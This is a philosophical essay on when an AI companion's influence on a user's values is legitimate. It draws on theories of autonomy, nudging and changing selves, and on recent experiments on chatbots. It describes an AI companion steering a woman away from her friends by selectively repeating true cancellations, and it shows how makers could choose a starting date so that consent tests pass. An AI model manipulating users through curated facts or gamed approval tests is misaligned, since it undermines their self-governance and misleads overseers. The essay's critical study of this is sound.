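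Conversation alone can change a person's standards. In "Responsibility for Self" (1976), the philosopher Charles Taylor described a man who struggles with over-eating and sees this as a struggle between dignity and degradation. A friend might persuade him that it is really about cholesterol, his weight and whether he can climb stairs. Taylor thought such redescriptions could be more or less faithful to reality, so the friend may be doing him a service. Whether or not the new description is more faithful, the man will now judge his appetite in its terms. Ana's companion did something similar if it taught her to call her wish to see her friends "guilt".

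De Marco (2021) discusses the same obstacle, which he calls "hard cases", in *Nonconsensual neurocorrectives, bypassing, and free action*. He asks whether a state may change offenders' brains without their consent, and examines theories that say people can be unfree when an influence bypasses their capacities to assess, endorse and sustain their own values. In one of his examples, also from Mele, scientists implant a devoted father's values overnight in Paul, a selfish father. The next morning Paul thinks it over, embraces the new values wholeheartedly and borrows a large sum for his daughter's first year at college.

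Some of these theorists say that Paul is unfree because he lacked a fair opportunity to evaluate his new values. Paul did evaluate them, but De Marco explains that other implanted attitudes wholly guided his evaluation. In a contrasting case, manipulators give a woman named Judith only a powerful desire to punch her friend. The rest of her mind is unchanged, so she can examine the desire and reject it. De Marco found that no theorist of this kind had yet fully solved cases like Paul's.

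Mele has sketched one way implanted values could become a person's own. Suppose Paul always valued his own happiness above everything else, and the scientists left that value unchanged. Over the following year, he discovers that nothing makes him happier than his children. He can then endorse his implanted values on the basis of a value he has always held.

This suggests checking a shaped endorsement by asking whether any value the influencer left alone supports it. Lena may have loved her dog for years and hated seeing him in pain. If she can reason from that to her view of pigs on her own, her endorsement no longer rests only on the neuroscientists' work. The check becomes harder as the influence spreads, because fewer untouched values remain to start from.

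### Reasons, and who selects them

A third family of theories holds that an endorsement is a person's own if it answers to reasons. Knutzen (2020), in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*, defends a demanding version on which autonomy means responding to genuine reasons and values. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza require only that the pattern of reasons a person recognizes be minimally grounded in reality, but they also require that she has taken responsibility for the process that produces her action (*Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). They add the second requirement because of cases like Judith's, in which an implanted desire leads her to throw a punch. Cyr, in *The Parallel Manipulation Argument*, points out that the desire is not literally irresistible and that, on their view, the process behind the punch does respond to reasons, yet she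 clearly isn't responsible for it.

The demand for reasons does separate Rosa from Lena. If her brother's arguments had been poor, Rosa would probably have noticed and kept eating bacon without guilt. Lena would have woken up with the same endorsement however bad the arguments were. But if the neuroscientists left her reasoning intact, she can respond to reasons afterward. She can read about farming and talk to people who disagree, and may change her mind. Her endorsement wasn't her own on the first morning, but it could become her own over time.

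The family has more difficulty with a persuader who leaves the listener's reasoning alone but controls the information she reasons from. Ana's companion could do this without lying. Suppose Ana and a friend made twenty plans between March and autumn. Six fell through, and Ana enjoyed most of the fourteen that went ahead. The companion mentions each cancellation twice, usually when Ana is tired, and never brings up the evenings that went well. Ana has then heard twelve true reminders that her friend lets her down and none that her friend turns up. When she checks her messages, she finds all six cancellations.

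On a weak version of the theory, nothing has gone wrong, because Ana weighs the considerations she has in mind and would weigh others if she had them. The notes to *Personal Autonomy* suggest that such theories may appeal to people partly because they fail to distinguish governing oneself from having control over one's life. This distinction seems to fit Ana fairly well, since she does her own thinking, but about material that the companion picked.

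A strong version requires the conclusion to fit the reasons that actually exist. If the friend is good company and cancels less than a third of the time, Ana's low opinion of her probably fails this test. But if the friend were unkind in ways the companion never mentioned, the same one-sided talk would have led Ana to the right answer, and her endorsement might pass by luck. An AI applying this version would also have to know what Ana has reason to value, so it would again be relying on its own judgement of her good.

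A better test would cover the whole process, including how the companion chose what to say and whether it would have spoken differently if the friend had been reliable. If the friend had cancelled only once, the companion could have mentioned that cancellation twelve times. If it would have found something discouraging to say about any friend, its choice of facts did not depend on whether this friend was worth seeing. In that case, Ana's endorsement did not depend on that either, even though she reasoned carefully.

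Selection isn't a fault in itself, because every adviser has to choose which facts to mention and in what order, and a good one repeats what matters. Rosa's brother was selective too, and probably sent her more films of slaughterhouses than of well-treated animals. But Rosa knew he was campaigning, so she could discount what he told her and ask a cousin who keeps pigs. Ana may take the companion's remarks as sympathy and not notice that together they amount to an argument. If she knew that it mentioned only cancellations, she would want to know how many plans had gone ahead.

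This kind of influence is hard to detect from a transcript because each sentence would pass a fact-check. An investigator would need to see what the companion left out, or compare what it tells users whose friends cancel plans with what it tells users whose friends never do.

### Three ways to love jazz

Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, applies these questions to AI in *The Value Change Problem*, a sequence of posts whose argument she also presented in a 2023 workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*. She argues that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how they change. Legitimacy in her sense depends on how a change comes about, not on whether the new values are good, so the people in her three main examples all end up with the same new value, a love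 of jazz.

Daniel falls asleep at a concert that a friend has taken him to, but he suspects he is missing something. He spends weeks listening closely and going to more concerts until he comes to love the music. Ammann calls Daniel's early motive a "proleptic reason", the philosopher Agnes Callard's term for a reason based on a value that a person can so far only partly grasp. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and psychoactive drugs to make its members love the music. Finley has no interest in jazz until a recommendation algorithm starts showing them videos about it, and within weeks they are obsessed.

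Ammann proposes that the difference is how much each person determined the process and could slow, halt or redirect it. Daniel could have stopped at any time, whereas the cult set out to take that ability away from Elsa. Finley's case is mixed. They could close the app, but they never went looking for jazz, and the algorithm was meant to earn a company money and may have encouraged compulsive viewing. Rosa would count with Daniel, even though her brother started the process, but Lena was asleep at the only moment when she could have objected.

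Ammann's proposal has an advantage over Christman's because it depends on what a person could do while the change was under way, rather than on her final opinion. Someone who has come to approve of everything may still have had no chance to stop it. But the advantage is only partial, because people can redirect a change only if they notice it and have some standard by which it is going wrong. If that standard changes too, they may keep the power to stop and never have a reason to use it.

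Ammann also warns against the opposite mistake, in which AI prevents people from changing in legitimate ways. She describes one mechanism, "value collapse", which she takes from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. When people turn a value into an explicit measure, they attend more to what the measure captures and less to everything else. Students who work for grades may stop noticing their own curiosity, which makes it harder for them to see what the grades leave out. An AI assistant could have this effect across much of a person's life. If it suggests hobbies based on its user's existing values, he may never come across a hobby that would have given him new values.

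So an AI could not make itself safe by refusing to influence anyone or by holding people to the values they had when they signed up, since either policy would have kept Daniel asleep at the concert.

One reader of the posts first suggested that direct interference with the brain is illegitimate, then thought of antidepressants, which can change what people value and which many patients are glad to have taken. Perhaps the change must be voluntary, but a patient might willingly take a drug without knowing that it would give him schizophrenia. Perhaps, then, people must approve of the change in advance. But the same reader imagined a pill that comes with a million dollars and makes whoever takes it one percent more like a mass murderer. Each pill makes the next more tempting, so a gentle person could consent at every step and become someone he would once have dreaded.

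Another reader compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. The reader thought such a change might be acceptable, even if the person couldn't halt it, as long as she would endorse it both now and after ideal reflection. Ammann saw the appeal of this, but she doubted that there is always a single idealized self to consult and didn't see how anyone would find out what that self accepts. She admitted that her criterion rules out some good changes, such as pressing a button that would magically make everyone in the world peaceful.

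One reader rejected the project, arguing that people should never want their most basic values to change, and that what looks like legitimate change is only a change in how people pursue those values. On this account, Daniel always valued beauty and merely found some in jazz. That may be true of Daniel, but it is harder to believe of everyone who becomes a parent or loses a faith. The reader also conceded that real people aren't coherent enough to have fixed values of this kind.

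The murder pill case shows that self-determination at each step is not enough to make a change acceptable, and the bridge case suggests that the ability to stop may not always be necessary. Ammann calls her account a starting point that needs testing against cases from parenting and education. Her account is still a sensible default for an AI, since an AI that changes people's values slowly and openly leaves them time to object.

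### If nobody is self-made

A sceptic could reply that these distinctions are empty. Rosa didn't choose her brother, the parents who taught her to care about suffering, or the school that taught her to follow an argument. One of Ammann's readers observed that people take on the values of each new social group they join, at first as a sort of mask, and that nobody thinks this is sinister. If outside influence shapes everything a person values and how they reason, calling some of it legitimate may only express approval of the results.

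Defenders of autonomy largely accept that outside influences shape people's values. Christman opened *Autonomy and Personal History* by saying that no person is self-made. According to the Routledge entry, nobody would be autonomous if autonomy required people to create their values from nothing; they need only be able to assess their values critically. The theorists De Marco discusses add that small influences, such as bad digestion or a rise in blood sugar, bypass people's judgement every day but rarely make anyone unfree. These theorists are concerned with changes that are large enough to matter and hard for the person to resist or undo.

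The sceptic's conclusion doesn't follow either. Light causes people to see a tree, and a fever can cause them to see one that isn't there. Both experiences have outside causes, but only the first depends on whether there is a tree. Similarly, Rosa's new view, unlike Lena's, depended on whether the arguments seemed good to her. That would be true even if Rosa's upbringing had determined every step of her reasoning.

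The objection does rule out any test that requires people to judge their values from a standpoint that nobody influenced. Endorsement-based care doesn't require such a standpoint, because the support for a permission only has to be independent of the AI. If Ana's mother taught her what a good friend is, Ana can use that lesson to judge her AI companion, because the companion had no part in teaching it.

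### Ana in autumn

Frankfurt would say that Ana's preference for the companion is her own, as long as she has no reservations about it and it fits with the rest of her character. How she came to have it would make no difference.

Watson's "Free Agency" gives Ana a little more help in judging whether her approval is her own. Watson noticed that some desires affect people's judgement only while the desires last, and that in calm moments before and after, the same people would disagree with that judgement. If Ana approves of her evenings with the companion while she is with it, but spends a weekend away from her phone wishing she wanted to be with her friends, her approval may be a symptom of the desire rather than one of her values. If she still approves on the weekend, Watson's theory gives no further reason to doubt that the approval is her own.

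Applying Christman's conditions means showing her the record, including the twelve reminders and the fourteen evenings that the companion never mentioned. If she would have resisted had she seen this happening, the new preference isn't hers. If she wouldn't have resisted, the reason matters. She may think the companion had a point about that friend. Or her calm reaction may rely on standards of reflection that the companion helped to supply. If so, she could try judging the record as she would have in spring, by leaving her phone at home and talking to her sister, although her old habits of reflection were fallible too.

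Mele's own condition doesn't apply to Ana. As De Marco sets it out, it covers people whose values change suddenly and radically because something bypassed their judgement, and Ana changed over months through conversation. But Mele offers it to explain cases like Paul's, not as a complete account of unfreedom, so Ana may still be unfree even though she falls outside it.

On a theory based on reasons, whether her opinion is her own depends on what the companion would have said about better friends. If it would have praised them and encouraged her to go out, her opinion is probably her own, even though she wouldn't have reached it alone. If it would have gradually undermined her opinion of them too, her endorsement largely reflects how the companion behaves and is almost no evidence of what her friends are like.

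On Ammann's account, Ana resembles Finley more than Daniel or Elsa. She could have deleted the companion on any evening. But she turned to it for company, with no sense that she ought to care less about her friends, and she may not have realized that her values were changing while she could still influence the change. Ammann's warning about blocked change applies to her too. Suppose Ana reviews the whole record, sees her friends for a few weeks, and decides that she does prefer quiet evenings at home. A companion that kept nudging her towards the person she was in spring would then be blocking that change.

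## Does it help to ask people before as well as after?

Most of these ways of judging Ana's endorsement require a detailed history of how she formed it, and the companion's makers have most of that history. Policymakers often use a simpler test, which relies on what a person thinks of the result. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed it in *Nudge* (2008), their book about steering people's choices without restricting them. A nudge can be a reminder, a warning label, or a default that enrols employees in a pension unless they opt out. Thaler and Sunstein wanted nudges to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves", so the test is called the as-judged-by-themselves test.

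The test in *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) resembles subsequent consent, but nobody has to ask the person anything. It depends on what she would say after the nudge if she had all the relevant evidence, plenty of time, unlimited powers of reasoning and no irrational habits of thought. Pettigrew adds that she should consider whether she is glad that someone nudged her, as well as whether she is glad of her choice. Some people would rather make their own mistakes, and they could be pleased with a pension and still resent being nudged into it.

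### When the nudge creates the preference

In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) divides nudges into three categories. In the first, people already have a clear preference and the nudge helps them act on it. For example, Luke has heart disease and wants to take his pills but forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages. The second category covers self-control. Ted, a smoker who wishes he had never started, quits because he can't bear the pictures of sick people that a new law puts on cigarette packets. Sunstein describes such people as having second-order preferences, which the nudge strengthens. The companion's reminders in spring belong here too.

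The third category contains preferences that the nudge itself creates or changes. Mary is enrolled by default in a cheap health insurance plan with limited cover, and she prefers that plan. If the default had been the expensive, comprehensive plan, she would have preferred that one. Thomas can't decide whether to have an operation, and he will follow his doctor's advice whether the doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing or by agreeing. Ana's endorsement in autumn is in this category if the companion's talk produced it.

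Since Mary will be content with either plan, a policymaker can't use the test to decide which one to make the default. Sunstein accepts this, and thinks the policymaker must then look directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people tend to pick when they choose actively. But he argues that the test still rules out some nudges. His example is Gretchen, who enjoyed high-calorie lunches until her employer made salad the most visible option in the cafeteria, and who now enjoys salad. If she had disliked it, the nudge would have failed the test. He admits that this may not be entirely comforting when the nudger can change what people prefer, and he recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero has come to love Big Brother.

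The test therefore rules out less when the nudger is better at changing minds. A companion that talks to Ana every night could probably get her to like far more outcomes than a rearranged cafeteria could.

### Sugden's reply

The economist Robert Sugden argues in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016) that *Nudge* uses the phrase "as judged by themselves" in two senses without distinguishing them. The first fits a story about a dinner party where Thaler took away a bowl of cashew nuts that his guests were eating too fast. They thanked him at once, so they plainly agreed that they had been giving in to temptation. The second sense concerns "latent preferences", a form of idealized preferences. It covers many more cases, but in those cases the judgement is an expert's. Sugden imagines Bill, who has eaten a fatty diet for years and believes he eats sensibly.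 An expert may be right that Bill should eat less fat, but can't claim that this is Bill's own judgement.

Sunstein and Sugden also disagree about how often people admit to weak self-control. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control problem, large or small, and 70 percent said they did. Sugden objected in a 2018 reply that this set a very low bar, and that the question's opening words, "Many people believe", were themselves a nudge. He proposed looking at how many people use devices to restrain themselves, such as the "panic buttons" that lock gamblers out of their own accounts. Customers of one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users were locking about 3,000 accounts a week. Most participants in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's phone experiment used a device of the same kind, so Sunstein may be right at least about phones.

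Sugden's objection to the third category matters more for Ana. Sunstein assumes that Thomas will be happy with his decision once he has made it. But Thomas decides while thinking about the operation in the terms his doctor chose. If he looks at a medical website shortly before surgery and finds the opposite emphasis, he may wish he had refused. Sugden concludes that because Thomas's judgement depends on how the choice is framed, we can't use that judgement to decide how to frame the choice. Hausman (2025), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, likewise argues that the "purified" preferences on which *Nudge* relies conflict with evidence that people have no stable ranking of their options and construct one when they have to choose.

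Ana might approve of her evenings when the companion raises the subject but have doubts when her sister does. Anyone applying the test must first decide which conversation counts, and they can't use the test itself to decide that.

### Glad because the nudge worked

Thomas's approval may last only until he opens another website, but other choices change people permanently. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes what someone values. Paul and Sunstein (2025) accept in *As Judged by Themselves* that the test gives no unique answer about choices that lead to such experiences, because people might be happy whichever option they chose.

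Pettigrew illustrates the difficulty with a case he calls Happy Parent. A man has no children and prefers it that way, because he values his time with friends, his volunteering and the money he can give away. He knows from talking to parents that if he adopted, he would probably love the child so much that his preference would reverse. Suppose the government nudges him into adopting. His values change as he predicted and he is glad of the nudge, so it passes the test. Yet the nudge seems illegitimate, because the government steered him towards an end he didn't have, knowing that he would then acquire it. If the government had nudged him to stay child-free, he would have been happy with that too.

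In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009), Elizabeth Harman explains why the expectation of being glad later can be a poor guide to what to do. It is often a good guide, as when she worked on a paper instead of going to a film because she knew she would be glad the next day. She sets aside cases where the later gladness would be unreasonable, such as taking a drug that makes people happy with terrible decisions. Her harder case is a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. If the girl has one, she will love the child and reasonably be glad that it exists. But her life would go much better if she waited, and she can see this now.

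Harman's explanation is that love will give the mother a reason to prefer having had her child, and the girl doesn't yet have that reason. Harman would be glad she had worked on the paper because it was the better choice, so her gladness was a sign that it was. The young mother would be glad because she loves her child, whether or not it had been wise to conceive. Harman thinks later gladness is similarly unreliable when people feel it because they can't identify with the person they would otherwise have become.

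Ana may have grown fond of the companion and no longer identify with the woman who wanted to go out with her friends. It is debatable whether fondness for an AI deserves the same respect as love for a child. But even if Ana's attitude in autumn is perfectly reasonable, it may be very weak evidence of whether the months of talk were good for her.

A simpler explanation is that a fact can't justify an act if the fact depends on that act. This would account for Happy Parent, who is glad only if he adopts, and would also rule out circular permission. Harman discusses the idea but doubts that it explains every case. There may be people who would reasonably regret doing the right thing and would reasonably be glad if they had avoided it. Such a person would prefer to have avoided it whatever she did, so her preference doesn't depend on her act. It still doesn't justify avoiding the right thing.

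How glad people are afterwards doesn't settle the matter either. Harman describes a mother of four who is only just managing. With a fifth child, she and the other four would be considerably worse off. Yet she would be gladder to have had the fifth than she would ever be to have stopped at four, because people feel more strongly about a child they love than about having been prudent.

### Approval at both times

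An obvious fix is to require the person's approval before the nudge as well as after it. The nudge in Happy Parent fails this test, because the man would have rejected it beforehand. The companion's talk would probably fail too, judged by what Ana wanted in spring.

Asking people both before and after would still allow many changes of mind. Sunstein describes Jonathan, who liked making calls while he drove until vivid warnings put him off. He might have objected to the warnings when he first saw them, but the test assumes full information, and he would presumably have welcomed them if he had understood the danger. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Giang values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued frivolity a little more. He expects to change if he spends time with his friend Gail, and he could approve of that change from start to finish.

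The repair fails in a case Pettigrew calls Unhappy Parent. A man rates life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If he adopts, his ratings will fall to 12 for the life he has and 8 for the one he gave up. He would approve of a nudge towards adopting both beforehand, because 128 is more than 120, and afterwards, because 12 is more than 8. But he would be living a life he rates at 12 when he could have had one he would still rate at 120. Pettigrew thinks he would do better to stay child-free and put up with a slight regret.

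The man's approval before and after shows only that he ranks parenthood higher both times, and that ranking stays the same even as he comes to think much less of both lives. A company could exploit this if its users already slightly preferred its product. It wouldn't need to make them like the product more, as long as it lowered their opinion of the alternatives by more than their opinion of the product.

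### Counting the future self

Pettigrew keeps the requirement that the person approve both before and after, but changes the values on which they base their approval. He calls the value someone places on a whole life at a particular time a "local utility". In his view, people who make a big decision are choosing on behalf of all their past, present and future selves, so they should use a weighted average of those selves' local utilities, which he calls a "global utility". A nudge is legitimate if the person's global utilities favour it both before and after.

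Pettigrew tries this on both parents, supposing that each gives his present self a weight of 3/4 and his future self 1/4. In Happy Parent, the man first rates parenthood at 8 and the child-free life at 12, and if he adopts, he will come to rate parenthood at 128. Someone who stays child-free keeps his original values. From the present self's point of view, the results are:

- Happy Parent, adopting: (3/4 × 8) + (1/4 × 128) = 38
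- Happy Parent, staying child-free: (3/4 × 12) + (1/4 × 12) = 12
- Unhappy Parent, adopting: (3/4 × 128) + (1/4 × 12) = 99
- Unhappy Parent, staying child-free: (3/4 × 120) + (1/4 × 120) = 120

The nudge in Unhappy Parent now fails, rightly. But the nudge in Happy Parent passes, although Pettigrew introduced it as one that seemed illegitimate. He accepts the new verdict because the man's global utilities will favour adoption even more strongly once he is a parent. A man can sensibly reason this way about his own life, because his future self will have to live with the decision. It is much riskier to judge a government this way, because the government helps to create the future self whose enthusiasm justifies the nudge.

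The enthusiasm doesn't have to be as great as in Pettigrew's example. With the same weights, adoption wins if the future parent rates his life at anything above 24. More generally, if *w* is the weight on the future self and *v* is the value he will place on being a parent, the present self approves when

8(1 − *w*) + *vw* > 12, or equivalently *v* > 8 + 4/*w*.

A man who gave his future self a weight of 1/10 would approve if *v* were above 48, and at a weight of 1/100 he would approve if *v* were above 408. For any weight above zero, some level of enthusiasm is high enough to win his approval, and Pettigrew thinks people are normally obliged to give every self some weight. He makes an exception for selves whose values they find morally abhorrent, but few people would feel that way about a love of quiet evenings with an AI.

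Harman's mother of four shows a further danger in practice, which is that an AI could confuse how strongly people feel about a whole life with how much they value it. Pettigrew's numbers are supposed to measure value, but an AI that estimated them from Ana's warmth or the hours she spends with it could easily end up measuring her feelings instead.

### Who sets the weights?

The verdict also depends heavily on the weights. At Pettigrew's original values, Happy Parent would approve of adopting if he gave his future self a weight of just over 1/30. Unhappy Parent would approve beforehand if he gave his future self less than about 7 percent, and only his later answer could stop the nudge. Susanne Burri, in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022), points out that the theory's only rational constraint on the weights is that they add up to one. Pettigrew offers reasons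 for favoring some weights, such as giving more to selves who resemble the present one, but Burri finds that these give limited guidance.

Pettigrew admits that a nudger may not know a person's weights. He suggests inferring them from what the person says and has chosen before, and from how other people behave. If someone says he can't recognize himself in the parent he would become, he will probably give that parent little weight. A companion that has talked to Ana for months would have plenty of this evidence, but its makers would gain from interpreting it in their own favour.

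Often there are no weights to discover, because the person has never set them. Many people have not thought about how much their retired selves should matter when they decide what to save. Pettigrew would allow a nudge in such cases only with strong evidence that the person, given the chance to set the weights, would set them in a way that favoured the nudge both before and after it. He rejects nudges that set the weights for the person. He objects to letting a government, or perhaps any actor with great power over someone's life, shape that person's ends, which he compares to party propaganda in schools. He doesn't think the objection can be a loss of autonomy, at least if autonomy means endorsing one's ends after reflecting on how they were formed, since the nudged parent does endorse his.

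Ana might well work out her weights while talking to the companion, so evidence about how she would set them is hard to separate from its influence. The companion could encourage her to feel close to the person she would become. Pettigrew notes that people often give more weight to selves in whom they recognize themselves, and *Future You* (2025) describes an earlier chatbot that played young adults' future selves and strengthened their sense of connection to those selves.

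An AI might also choose which future self a person meets. Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, recruited 192 people aged 18 to 28 who were each unsure about a decision, such as whether to apply to law school or medical school. Some talked to an animated portrait of themselves, aged by thirty years and speaking in a copy of their voice, which described life after choosing one option. They moved towards that option significantly more often than a control group who only imagined the future. Participants who met a future self for each option moved in both directions. The avatars may have persuaded people by giving them reasons, without changing how much their future selves mattered to them. But whoever chose the avatar could influence the decision before the participant had lived with either option.

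The standard of good reasoning raises a similar question. Suppose a man pays £140 a month into his pension and someone wants to nudge him to pay £200. Whether he would agree once he lost his irrational habits depends on whether it is irrational to care so little about his old age. Pettigrew thinks the nudger should nearly always use the man's own standard, unless misleading evidence led him to it. Pettigrew also notes that a choice can change someone's standard, but he doesn't say whether to use the earlier or the later one when that happens. Ana's standards may also differ between spring and autumn.

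### The tests applied to Ana

The invented ratings below show how highly Ana, on reflection, values a life in which she spends most evenings with her friends and one in which she spends them with the companion. Without the companion's influence, she would have kept her spring ratings. The weighted test gives her present self a weight of 3/4 and her future self 1/4, except in the last row, where the two count equally. The weighted column compares the companion with her friends, as seen in spring.

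| What happens to Ana | Spring: friends / companion | Autumn: friends / companion | Approval after | Approval before and after | Pettigrew's weighted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She becomes fairly keen on the companion | 60 / 52 | 40 / 72 | Pass | Fail | 57 against 60: fail |
| She becomes extremely keen on it | 60 / 52 | 40 / 120 | Pass | Fail | 69 against 60: pass |
| She already slightly prefers it, then loses interest in both | 60 / 64 | 4 / 8 | Pass | Pass | 50 against 60: fail |
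| She becomes fairly keen and weighs both selves equally | 60 / 52 | 40 / 72 | Pass | Fail | 62 against 60: pass |

The companion passes the original test in every row. It can go from failing the weighted test to passing it by making Ana keener, as in the second row, or by persuading her to give her future self more weight, as in the last.

Requiring the companion to pass both of the stricter tests would stop it in all four rows. But some good changes would also fail, including Happy Parent's, even if he went on to love his child for forty years. That may be acceptable when the influencer has a stake in the result. Designers face a related choice when they decide whether an AI's objective should use people's initial or final preferences.

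Ana's answer in spring protects her in the first, second and last rows, because she gave it before the companion had changed her mind. But she talks to the companion every day, and there is no clear point at which its influence began. Suppose its makers took June as the starting point, when Ana already rated the companion at 62 and her friends at 55. If she then became fairly keen, as in the first row, she would approve both before and after, and the weighted test would give the companion 64.5 and her friends 55. The companion would pass both of the tests it failed when the starting point was spring.

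## How far do today's AI systems change what people value?

Whether the makers start counting in spring or in June matters only if the companion can noticeably change Ana within a few months. Experiments on real AI systems have mostly used much shorter exposures, often a single conversation of five or ten minutes, but have still found changes in what people believe, how harshly they judge other people's behaviour, which values they put first and whose company they want.

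A person can change in any of these ways without changing what she endorses. Ana might come to believe that her friend is unreliable, or want to spend more time with the companion, and still wish she didn't. None of the studies below asked people directly what they wanted to want, so it matters what each one measured.

### Moral judgements after five minutes

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) showed 53 young adults in Hong Kong eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. Participants rated how immoral each act was, from 1 to 9, and then talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating. For the other four, a different chatbot discussed a neutral topic, such as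 whether the person preferred cats or dogs. Participants then rated the act again, and 47 of them rated all eight again about two weeks later.

The persuading chatbot had instructions to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below 5 without saying so, and to pick a direction at random for a rating of exactly 5. It did this mainly by choosing what to bring up. To make people more lenient, it asked about the pressure on the wrongdoer or whether the damage could be repaired. To make them stricter, it asked about lasting harm and who else might suffer. Ana's companion used much the same method when it mentioned only the cancelled plans.

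Among the 26 people whom the chatbot pushed in both directions, the average rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44 immediately after it pushed for strictness and was 4.67 two weeks later. When it pushed for leniency, their average fell from 7.49 to 7.10 and then to 6.97. Among all 47 people, the average fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81 after the push for leniency. Ratings of the acts that nobody discussed stayed close to 5.4. The ratings given immediately afterwards and two weeks later don't differ significantly for either push, although the paper's abstract describes the effects as growing over that time.

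The weak point is that the starting rating decided which way the chatbot pushed. Suppose a woman's settled view of some act is 7, but on any given day she might answer 6, 7 or 8. If researchers take only the days when she says 8 and ask her again later, her new answers will average 7, although her view hasn't changed. This effect, called regression to the mean, lowers high ratings and raises low ones, just as the chatbot was trying to do. The overall control average can't show it because the two shifts cancel out.

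To check for regression to the mean, Teng and colleagues split the control ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below. Neither set changed significantly over the five minutes, and the ratings the chatbot had targeted moved significantly more. Regression to the mean therefore probably doesn't explain the immediate effect.

The two-week result is less certain. By then, control ratings (those for acts that weren't discussed) that began high had fallen significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. The paper interprets this as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but the fall in the control ratings also narrowed the gap between the two groups. A better test would compare the whole change from first rating to last with the change in control ratings that started at similar levels, and the paper doesn't report that comparison. For ratings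 that began low, the difference between discussed and undiscussed acts over the two weeks wasn't significant.

The overall "persuasion index" doesn't solve the problem. For the discussed acts, it counts movement in the chatbot's direction as positive, which nearly always means movement towards the middle, while for the control acts it counts only upward movement as positive. Regression to the mean would therefore raise the score for the discussed acts but partly cancel out for the control acts.

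The immediate effect might also have come from spending five minutes thinking about the act, which could lead people to a more moderate rating whoever they talked to. People who spent the time discussing cats and dogs could just repeat their first answer. If the chatbot had pushed in a randomly chosen direction in each conversation, the results would have shown which explanation was right.

Although its title refers to "moral values", the study measured only moral judgements about particular acts. In a pilot, people felt rather unsure about these acts, with average confidence ranging from 3.57 to 5.45 on a nine-point scale. The chatbot had little consistent effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoer deserved. Someone who comes to judge a father half a point less harshly for insisting that his son become a pilot hasn't necessarily changed what she cares about.

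### Value priorities when the AI takes no side

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 US adults to advise strangers on three real dilemmas, one at a time. In one, a person had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying put with a partner who liked where they lived. Before giving advice on their second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written account of the considerations. The models weren't meant to persuade anyone, and their instructions named no values and prohibited recommendations.

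After each dilemma, participants filled in part of a standard values questionnaire, which describes different people and asks how much each is like the respondent. The researchers first subtracted each participant's average answer, so that someone who gave high marks to everything wouldn't appear to care more about any one value. They then calculated

personal focus = (4*OC* + 3*SE*)/7 − (5*CO* + 5*ST*)/10.

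*OC* is openness to change, including independence. *SE* is self-enhancement, including achievement and power. *CO* is conservation, including security and tradition, and *ST* is self-transcendence, including concern for others. The weights match the number of questions on each value. A positive score means the person puts personal interests ahead of social ones.

Personal focus rose by 0.43 points on a six-point scale after a conversation with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, compared with people who only read. These effects are between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, about as large as those of exercises that researchers design to change people's values. Nearly all of the increase came from self-enhancement, the weight participants gave to getting ahead, and their reported concern for other people did not fall much.

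By the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had almost vanished, ranging from −0.06 to +0.08, and none of the contrasts was significant. The people who had talked to a model moved back by 0.20 to 0.27 points. The readers also drifted slowly towards personal focus throughout the session, which accounts for roughly a third of the narrowing.

The conversations took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, so extra time to think may explain some of the shift. It is also unclear why all three models moved people the same way. Rahman and colleagues suspect the cause is the Western and individualist leanings that earlier audits found in such models, but they didn't test this. The dilemmas also belonged to strangers, and people may react differently when the decision is their own.

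An effect that fades within one short session could still matter for endorsement-based care, depending on when the AI asks. If the companion asked Ana at the end of a long evening whether she was happy with how she spent her time, her answer might reflect priorities that would be gone by the next morning. Some shifts in values last much longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment without AI in which the effects of one 30-minute exercise were still detectable four weeks later. Nobody knows yet how daily conversations like these with an AI affect people's values.

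### Wanting an AI's company

The research closest to Ana's story is *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026). Shi, Fang and colleagues asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text chat with one or the other, regardless of their choice. The final analysis covered 944 people across two experiments, one using GPT-4o and the other Claude Opus 4.6. Afterwards, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person.

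Most of the gap seems to come from people who talked to a stranger and became more willing to choose a human again, rather than from the AI winning people over. Of the 529 people who talked to an AI, 358 (68 percent) had picked AI beforehand, and that share rose by only about two points. Of the 415 who talked to a stranger, 258 (62 percent) had picked AI beforehand, and that share fell by almost 17 points. This comparison is rough because the questions before and after weren't identical; the later one asked about some future experience.

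In conversation, people found the AI more supportive than they had expected, and strangers much less judgemental. A change in preference seems fairly good, whichever way it goes, if it happens because someone has learned what an option is like.

The same paper reports a study with OpenAI in which 981 participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose an AI, and whether they would choose a human, to talk to about personal issues. They could say yes to both.

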